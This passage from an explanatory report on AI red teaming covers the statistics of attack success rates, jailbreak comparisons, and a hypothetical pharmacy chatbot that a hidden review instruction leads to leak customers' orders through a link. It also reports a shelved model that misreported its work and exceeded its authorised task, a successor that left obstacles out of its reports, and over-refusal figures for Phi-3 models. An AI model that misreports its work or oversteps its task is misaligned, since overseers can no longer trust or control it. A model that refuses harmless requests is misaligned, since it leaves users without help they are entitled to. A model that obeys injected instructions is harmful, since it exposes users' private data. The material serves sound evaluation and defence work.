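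Suppose the product team retrains the generator and 30 of the next 50 pictures show a man. The share has fallen by 10 points, but that change is uncertain by about 19 points either way, so the retraining may have had no effect. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many pictures from each version.

A team could compare the share of pictured bosses who are men with an even split or with the share of real bosses who are men. The two standards may lead to different conclusions about bias, and generating more pictures won't settle which one is right. The result also applies only to the prompt the team used. Microsoft's four pictures came from a prompt with a standing secretary and a seated boss, and another scene might have given different results.

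### When two success rates are comparable

Companies use attack success rates to claim that a new model is safer than an old one, and researchers use them to claim that a new attack works better than others. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. They use the analogy of a drug trial, where it would be misleading to compare the share of patients alive three years after the old treatment with the share alive two years after the new one.

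"Comparison requires valid measurement" sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). To meet these conditions, a team has to specify what counts as success, what range of harmful requests it wants to learn about, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts are allowed.

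One published comparison of jailbreaks gave the two attacks unequal numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues tested their own method, generation exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a model chooses its next token. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for a gradient-based attack called GCG. But their method collected eight answers at each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, while GCG got one answer per request. A request that works on only 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

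Generation exploitation may still be the better attack, but these two numbers can't show that. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, each using a different string produced during its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment with 100 requests, collecting 49 answers to each request at every setting. When they counted only one answer per request, about 20% of requests succeeded at nearly all settings. But the rate rose as the settings made the model's choices more random if a success in any of the 49 answers counted. The extra randomness gave many requests a small chance of success where they previously had almost none, much like the difference between chatbots A and B.

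They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was graded as harmful. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed about 50 tries, reported a success rate of 88% for the best one against this model. The two studies used different graders, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either. Still, anyone who presents a new jailbreak should show that it works better than asking the same question 50 times without one.

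Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about politics, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two. A model that helpfully answered those last two would look less safe.

The models in these experiments are old, but the reasoning applies to any model. A company comparing two versions of its own product can meet both conditions if it keeps the requests, settings, number of tries and grading rules the same and checks the grader's errors on each version. The objection doesn't apply to a red team that only wants to show that a failure can happen, because Chouldechova and colleagues accept that one good example is enough for that.

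### What a clean result shows

Suppose the pharmacy sends its chatbot 520 harmful requests and finds no harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what the pharmacy could claim. Kaur chose 520 because AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains that many. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company, but readers can check its central arithmetic with a calculator.

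If the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of getting no harmful answers in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 520 trials and a harm rate of 1%, that chance is 0.5%, so getting no harmful answers is strong evidence that the rate is lower. With a harm rate of 0.1%, or one harmful answer per thousand such requests, the chance is 59%, so the chatbot would probably pass.

To find an upper limit, set the chance of a clean result to 5% and solve for the harm rate:

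(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.57%

The pharmacy can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. The same equation shows how many clean trials it needs to rule out a particular rate:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a 1% harm rate, this gives 298.1, so the pharmacy needs 299 clean trials. When *p* is small, the answer is close to 3/*p*, so ruling out a harm one-tenth as common takes ten times as many trials.

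| Harm rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out | Chance that 520 trials find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an example of the most a company could feasibly run. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests, a test of that size has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answers. Ten million such requests would produce about 100. A company might accept 100 offensive jokes, but not 100 usable sets of instructions for a weapon. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is this rare, because the rates are largely unknown. Where a harm may be that rare, Kaur advises companies to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building a bigger benchmark.

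Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favors a lower harm rate over a higher one. A clean run of 520 is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to distinguish those two rates.

Kaur found that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean run of 520 trials carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both results favour a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate, since we would expect about three harmful answers at 0.5% and about five at 1%. The company still can't ignore the harmful answer, because if testers can reproduce it, that proves the model is capable of giving it, and no number of clean trials can prove otherwise.

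### Testing the assumptions

Kaur's calculations assume independent trials, but test sets often contain many rewordings of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of requests in each group and *ρ* measures how closely the results within a group agree. With groups of ten and a *ρ* of only 0.1, 520 requests provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a 1% rate. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.

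Published results often omit the details needed for such a correction. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 recorded harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company sampled five answers to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so they can't work out how often a user would see one. In a preliminary review of nine public reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

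The calculations also assume that the grader detects every harm. If it detects 90%, ruling out a 1% rate takes 332 clean trials instead of 299, a small increase. But a larger sample doesn't help if the grader isn't checking for the right harm at all.

A clean result also doesn't automatically apply to requests that differ from those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This is unsurprising because most users aren't attacking anything. Real attacks would make a better comparison, but there is no large public collection of them. The problem is more obvious in the pharmacy's case. If all 520 requests were in English, we couldn't use the result to set an upper limit on how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice in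 Dutch.

A model may also behave differently, for better or worse, when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what was expected of them in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it didn't show how often they would respect warnings in real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is hard to know whether results hold outside the settings that researchers tested.

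Human red teaming needs a different calculation, because a tester who sends 100 messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial instead of 100. To judge what a failed attack shows, Kaur recommends trying the same approach on a model known to have the weakness. If the approach would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a failed attack would be nine times as likely with the acceptable model. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 requests with no harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

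If the approach would break both kinds of model 90% of the time, its failure is no evidence of which kind the team is testing. Kaur invented these percentages, and real ones would be hard to get, especially for the acceptable model, because someone would first have to establish that it is acceptable.

### From single prompts to conversations

Many safety tests grade a single reply to a single message. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The company wants a safety test to measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how serious that harm would be. This includes harm to people with innocent aims, such as someone asking about the right dose of a drug.

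Anthropic warns that a model may handle a user's first message well but fail by the fifth. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the company's example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

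That rule suits a scam that needs only one bad reply, but it makes the score depend on the conversation's length. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail 18% of ten-reply conversations and 33% of twenty-reply ones. Replies in a real conversation influence one another, so the actual figures would differ. Two companies still couldn't compare their failure rates fairly if one used much longer conversations.

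Testing a model with single messages can give very different results from testing it with conversations. Cisco (2026) tested 15 models both ways, and notes that HarmBench and several other popular benchmarks use only single messages. For eight of the models, the two attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, with conversations succeeding more often against some models and less often against others. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, single messages succeeded 34% of the time and conversations only 8%. Cisco sells AI security products, but its results don't simply favor longer tests, since they suggest that neither kind of test can replace the other.

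Anthropic also objects to treating every refusal as a success. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's view that refusing to engage with a user in crisis is a failure. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance. If the pharmacy measured only harmful compliance, a chatbot that refused to discuss medicines could have an attack success rate of zero.

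### Scoring the request and the response

This balance is especially difficult in cybersecurity, because defenders and criminals often ask for the same tools. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how graders at Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming to AI developers, handle this by scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model provided.

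Graders score the request before reading the response, since a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score the response by how much work it leaves for the user. A user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, but working code removes the first of those steps. The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. For example, providing a working scanner is a medium-severity failure if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders consider the whole conversation, so an attacker can't hide a dangerous tool by asking for it in three harmless-looking parts.

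In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. An AI grader counted a response as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst-performing model, whose weights are publicly available, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. The leading developers' closed models all stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

Giving every model the same prompts avoids one common mistake, and if the 1,849 prompts are independent, the sampling error on the 44% figure is only about two percentage points. The grader is a bigger source of doubt. The two scores below 1% show that it rarely mistakes a refusal for a violation, but refusals are easy to recognise. Those scores don't show how often it wrongly flags a detailed answer that would help a defender. The prompts were also single messages, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing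 models as coding agents that can run what they write.

Scale benefits if AI developers decide they need specialist testers, so it would be useful for someone without that interest to repeat the comparison. The gap between 44% and less than 1% is probably too large for grading errors alone to explain, but the exact figures are less certain.

### What people can do without the AI

Scale's graders estimate how much a response would help an attacker, but they don't watch anyone use it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should run experiments to measure that help directly. They complain that red-team exercises usually end when a model produces harmful content, and the reports rarely show what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

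They propose comparing three groups. In one, people do a task without AI but with the web and other ordinary tools. In another, the AI works alone. In the third, people work with the AI. The AI-only group shows whether people are contributing anything or just passing on the model's answer. The main measure is the uplift ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

If 6 of 30 people complete a task using ordinary tools and 15 of 30 complete it with a chatbot, the ratio of the success rates is 2.5. If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the AI has made a new kind of harm possible.

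The ratio can be misleading on its own. An increase from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5, while an increase from 40% to 80% gives only 2, although it adds ten times as many successes. With ten people in each group, the ratio could become infinite by luck if one person succeeds with the AI and nobody succeeds without it. Reports should therefore give the numbers behind the ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues also want samples large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm.

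Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to use a safe substitute task and show that performance on it predicts performance on the dangerous one. These studies can also take months, and the company may have released another model by then. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and using human trials only for spot checks, but those estimates would have the same weaknesses as the benchmarks.

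The results also depend on the choice of baseline. An attacker who can download a permissive model gains less from a new chatbot than one who has only a search engine, so a study that ignores such models may exaggerate the chatbot's effect. But if every company includes its competitors' models in the baseline, each release may seem to add little while attackers' abilities keep growing.

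## From finding to repair to release

Imagine that a member of the pharmacy's red team posts a product review with an instruction hidden in it. When a customer asks the chatbot about that product, the chatbot reads the review, looks up the customer's past orders and puts them into a link to an outside website. If the customer clicks, whoever runs the site can read the orders. The tester has found a failure, but customers are no safer until someone repairs it.

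### One finding, from report to closure

The engineer who receives the report starts by trying to reproduce the failure. If the attack works 12% of the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 53% chance of never seeing the failure and may dismiss the report. The tester should therefore supply the steps, the success rate and number of tries, the model version and its settings, and a log of the tools the chatbot used. The engineer can then remove one element at a time to see which ones the attack needs.

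A 12% success rate is a poor measure of severity. Posting a review takes an attacker almost no effort, and the review reaches everyone who asks about the product. If 10,000 customers ask, about 1,200 will get the link, and if one in 20 of those clicks, the attacker learns what 60 people have been prescribed, which the pharmacy can't undo. A jailbreak that makes the chatbot swear 90% of the time is less urgent, because only the person who asked for it sees the result.

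The report also needs an owner. The team that runs the reviews, the team that runs the order database and the outside company that supplies the model could each say the problem belongs to someone else. The chatbot team is the natural owner, because it decided to let one model read reviews and look up orders.

On the first day, that team stops the chatbot from reading reviews as a temporary fix. Over the next two weeks, it changes the software so that the chatbot can open past orders only after the customer presses a button. It also removes outside links from the chatbot's answers. After both changes, the chatbot can read reviews again.

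The red team repeats the attack on the repaired version. If 100 independent tries all fail, the team can say with 95% confidence that this attack now works less than 3% of the time. A real attacker would adapt, so the testers also write the instruction in another language, move it to a product page, and try it on a customer who has already pressed the button. Meanwhile, the chatbot team checks that customers can still reorder their medicines.

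Finally, the team turns the attack into a regression test, an automatic check that runs before every release and whenever the underlying model changes. The test should check whether order details leave the system, whatever wording the chatbot uses. It should also include variants of the attack that nobody uses in training, or the model may learn to pass the test without becoming safer. If some risk remains, the closed report should name the manager who accepted it.

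### Should the red team make the repairs?

Microsoft's red team leaves repairs to the product teams, which have the resources and know what else a change might affect. The arrangement also keeps the red team free to criticise, since testers who had designed a filter might be slow to look for ways around it. Making repairs would also take time away from trying new attacks.

The disadvantage of having product teams make the repairs is that the people who understand the attack hand the finding to people who may want to close the report quickly. A product team under pressure to launch can block the exact prompt in the report without fixing the weakness, or argue that the finding isn't serious. If a weakness affects ten products, ten teams may each patch it separately when one change to a shared model would have been better.

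Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks. They suggest that purple teaming, in which attack and defence continue together, may raise the cost of an attack more than a single round of red teaming would. They borrow this goal from ordinary cybersecurity, where defenders try to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Separate teams can work this way if the red team helps explain the weakness and has the right to retest before anyone closes the report.

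### What each repair can break

| Repair | What it can stop | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| More safety training | Many versions of a harmful request, including some that nobody listed | The model may refuse harmless requests or get worse at other tasks |
| Input filter | Known attacks, before the model reads them | It may block innocent messages and miss reworded attacks |
| Output filter | Harmful answers or private data, whatever prompt produced them | It may cut useful answers, and checking each one takes time |
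| Narrower permissions | Actions the model should never take, even if an attacker controls it | The product can do less, or the user has to approve more steps |
| Software patch | A specific flaw in ordinary code | Other software that relied on the old behaviour |
| Withdrawing a feature | Every attack that depends on the feature | Legitimate users lose it too |

Permissions and patches are the most reliable repairs for security harms, because they don't depend on the model's judgement. They're much less help with a chatbot that gives cruel advice, since it only writes text. Fixing that problem requires training, filters or keeping the chatbot off the subject.

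Filters can harm users even when they rarely make mistakes. If the pharmacy's customers send 100,000 legitimate messages a day and an input filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, 500 will go unanswered. Some will come from people with urgent questions about an overdose, because their messages look most like the ones the filter should stop.

### The Phi-3 break-fix cycle

Microsoft described repeated repairs to a family of small language models in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024). The three Phi-3 models had 3.8 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion weights, and the smallest could run on a phone. Each round of the break-fix cycle had five stages:

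1. The developers assembled safety data, both from public collections and from new examples that addressed the red team's findings.
2. They mixed it with ordinary training data. The model learned first from example answers and then from pairs of answers, one marked as better.
3. They measured safety and general quality, and chose which versions to send to the red team.
4. The central AI red team attacked those versions.
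5. The results of stages 3 and 4 showed which weaknesses the next round of training should address.

The red team worked independently of the people doing the safety training. It imitated a low-skilled user who asks directly for harmful content and an intermediate one who uses encodings and public jailbreaks. It tried both approaches in single messages and in conversations, and used PyRIT to automate much of the work. Testers checked PyRIT's scores and ran the intermediate user's conversations by hand. They also ran the same tests on competing models. The harms they looked for didn't necessarily match those in the training data, which made it harder for the models to do well just by learning the expected topics.

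After "several rounds", the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. Haider and colleagues note that ordinary users would see a lower percentage of harmful content than these tests found, because testers wrote the prompts to cause failures.

The paper gives good evidence that the whole process changed the models, but weaker evidence about how they would handle new attacks. The red team's findings shaped the training data, and the paper doesn't say whether the developers kept the test prompts out of it. It also doesn't give the number of rounds or the result of each one. Its claim that repeated rounds reduce more risks than a single round of training is plausible, but readers can't check it.

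Results on other tests were more mixed. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, some of which sound alarming, that most models should answer and 200 unsafe prompts that they should refuse. In a separate test, an AI attacker talked with each model and tried to get past its safety training.

| | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Phi-2 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused unsafe prompts | 75.0% | 96.5% | 79.0% | 1.5% | 81.5% |
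| Refused safe prompts | 23.2% | 26.4% | 12.4% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Produced harm in jailbreak conversations | 12.3% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 13.0% |

Phi-2, Microsoft's earlier model, refused almost nothing, while Phi-3-small refused 66 of the 250 safe prompts. A user who was refused an answer to an innocent question about a violent historical event might consider that a fault. Haider and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and only 6 safe ones, compared with 31 for Phi-3-medium, so some of Phi-3-medium's unnecessary refusals were probably avoidable.

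Role-play over several messages still got the later Phi-3.5-MoE model to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages tested.

### Who can delay a release

A red team can recommend delaying a release, but executives usually decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

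METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared leading developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The report lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the company has suitable protections. When a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level, the company's rules call for a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI can still release a model at that level. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes one that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity and released with protections originally built for GPT-6 Astra.

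#### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved a more powerful model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, shortly before its planned October launch. Internal tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

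One of the model's improvements may also have contributed to the problem. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. That persistence is useful when an agent is stuck, but it may also lead the agent to continue when it should ask permission. OpenAI had to weigh the benefit against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions.

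The case shows that safety tests can stop a commercial launch, and OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference. But the company ran the tests, set the passing standard and chose what to reveal. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, without identifying them. The reports credit internal testing in general, so they don't show how much the red team contributed.

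OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. So the delay didn't fix every problem with how OpenAI's models describe their work.

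#### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. Staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

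Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. The Decoder also reports that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test intermediate versions of a model that would change before release, while OpenAI said the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final models.

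Automation can make a fixed set of tests run faster, but it doesn't give experts much more time to notice something unexpected. A long testing period can also include little time with the final version. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to various versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch. Both sides in the 2025 dispute could be describing the same process accurately if most testing took place on early versions. A company could help settle such arguments by publishing when each group of testers received each version and what changed afterwards.

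#### The image generator that stayed online

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. He wasn't on the team that built it. CNBC reported in March 2024 that he had found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures, as well as pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. He had been raising concerns inside the company since December 2023 and had asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. Microsoft kept it available, and Jones then wrote to the company's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law.

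Ownership of the problem was unusually hard to settle here because the generator used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Microsoft referred Jones to OpenAI. Jones said that when he published an open letter about the model, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. OpenAI said it had investigated a technique he reported in December and found that the technique didn't bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had recommended that Jones use its internal reporting channels so that it could check his findings before he made them public.

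OpenAI's reply concerned that technique and doesn't explain why Copilot Designer produced the pictures CNBC described. Within days of the story, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts, including "pro choice", while others still produced violent images. Blocking a phrase is quick, but it also stops people who want a harmless picture on the subject. Jones, a Microsoft employee, reported the failure several times without getting the repair he wanted, and Microsoft made some changes only after publicity. The public evidence doesn't establish why the company rejected his request.

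### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing for the most powerful general-purpose models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, document its adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. A pharmacy that builds a chatbot on someone else's model wouldn't usually have to do this testing.

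California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. The law doesn't require a particular red-team exercise or an independent audit. It protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but the pictures Jones reported would fall well short of its definition of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar.

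Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act gives a company a defence in some cases if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing or red teaming. That could make companies less afraid to look for problems, but it doesn't require them to.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices relate to the Californian and European rules. OpenAI keeps this document separate from its Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently. So a model could meet its legal requirements and still fail the company's own standard, if the company chooses to enforce it.

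### What system cards reveal

A system card is often the only public record of how a model did in its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several messages, prompt injection, and outside tests by groups including the UK AI Security Institute. Its section on jailbreaks and prompt injection takes up about four pages, while the section on whether monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions takes up about 28, which suggests how far concern has moved towards agents.

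System cards can contain information that doesn't flatter the company. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI disclosed that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen during development and that it had responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests. By thezvi's reading, OpenAI's biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, which can help readers notice if the company edits its claims after publication.

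Other details are harder to find. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, an earlier model, said the older GPT-4o could solve a certain biology task after extra training but gave no such result for newer models. Kaur found that developers' reports also rarely give exact counts of failures and trials. Thezvi complains that OpenAI shows too little curiosity about why some of GPT-6.2's scores got worse.

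Companies have good reasons not to publish working attacks, especially before other products have been repaired. But a company could publish how many serious findings its red team reported, how many the product team repaired before launch, how many passed a retest, and who accepted the risk of the rest. Readers could then tell whether testing had changed the product.

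## Whether red teaming has made products safer

Red teams find real faults, and companies fix many of them. It is harder to tell whether customers end up safer, because an attacker who can't use one fault may find another. Companies have published several kinds of evidence, which the table ranks from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Who has published it |
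|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw found and fixed | The fault was real, and this attack no longer works | How many similar faults remain | Microsoft and OpenAI, among others |
| Lower attack rates after repair | The product resists the tested attacks better | How it handles new attacks | Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI |
| More effort for fresh attackers | Outsiders need more time, skill or money | Whether determined attackers give up | Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute for models it tests |
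| Fewer harms in use | People are better off | Which safety measure deserves the credit | OpenAI, in part |

The repairs described so far, such as Microsoft's fix for an outdated video program, belong in the first row. Each made a product safer in one respect. But a list of repairs doesn't include the faults that nobody found, so five repairs could have fixed most of a product's faults or almost none of them.

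OpenAI has come closest to measuring whether its product harms users less. In October 2025 it estimated that, after an update, ChatGPT's answers in sensitive mental health conversations fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often. The estimate measures how often answers were bad, not how often they harmed the people who read them. OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, so the improvement wasn't due to red teaming alone.

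### Before and after repairs

Meta published an early before-and-after measure in its July 2023 paper on the Llama 2 models. The company counted how many prompts per tester per hour drew an answer that broke its rules. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. Each new version also refused, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked on earlier ones.

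Counting tester-hours was a good way to measure the effort an attack takes. But Meta's testers may have grown tired or run out of ideas, which would lower the figure even if the model hadn't changed. They may also have become more skilled, which would hide some of the improvement. Meta could have separated these effects from changes in the model by asking a fresh group to attack the first and last versions without knowing which was which. Microsoft's 75% reduction for Phi-3 is open to similar doubt because the red team's findings shaped the training.

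Google DeepMind's study of its Gemini models is more informative. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) imagined a user who asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that an attacker wrote. The conversation also contains private information, such as a passport number. An attack succeeds only if Gemini uses a tool to send that information to the attacker in the correct format.

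Automated methods wrote the attacks and improved them using Gemini's responses. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one method succeeded on more than 70% of the test examples in every setting. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to find.

The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, pairing each with the response the model should have given. This training included the email tool but left out the calendar tool, so the calendar test shows how far the lesson carried over. These are the success rates of fresh attacks that the methods developed against each model:

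| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six attack success rates fell from 89% to 42%. (Shi and colleagues call this 47-point drop a reduction of about 47%.) Gemini 2.5 stopped nearly all the attacks from beam search, which produces apparently random text. The average success rate of the other two methods, which use ordinary language, fell only from 91% to 62%.

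Before running these fresh attacks, the team replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks that had worked against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between describing what happened in a test and judging that one system is safer than another. The fall to 18% accurately describes how some old attacks performed, but it is weak evidence that the new model is safer.

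A much simpler defence, a warning at the end of the prompt telling the model not to expose private information, did better in one case. With the warning, the strongest calendar attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 10.8% of the time. Training without the warning left the rate at 94.6% for Gemini 2.5, and adding the warning lowered it to 6.2%. But the warning could interfere when a user wants the assistant to share private details with someone. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it suits their simple one-step test and might do worse against a longer attack.

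The training didn't noticeably harm Gemini's general abilities, although many researchers had expected it to. The study doesn't show exactly how much the training helped, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, and Shi and colleagues think its greater capability made ordinary-language attacks harder to stop. They used the same three methods to write the training and test attacks, and they tested the model without the filters that protect the public product.

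OpenAI now trains an attacking model and its targets together, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The attacker, an internal model called GPT-Red, earns rewards for causing failures, while its targets earn rewards for resisting and still finishing their tasks. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training since GPT-5.3. It reports that on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, with no increase in unnecessary refusals.

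GPT-Red's direct attacks now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time, but OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still work. If each injection had an independent 3.8% chance of working, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 54% chance of at least one success. An outside check would be valuable because OpenAI built the attacker, the defence and the test.

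Giving a model more attacks to learn from doesn't necessarily make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. Under the most successful attack, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 tasks, while the other failed 11.

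With only 40 tasks, luck could explain much of that gap, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned little from the extra examples. A company that announces how many attacks its red team found has therefore not shown how much its product improved.

### How long fresh attackers need

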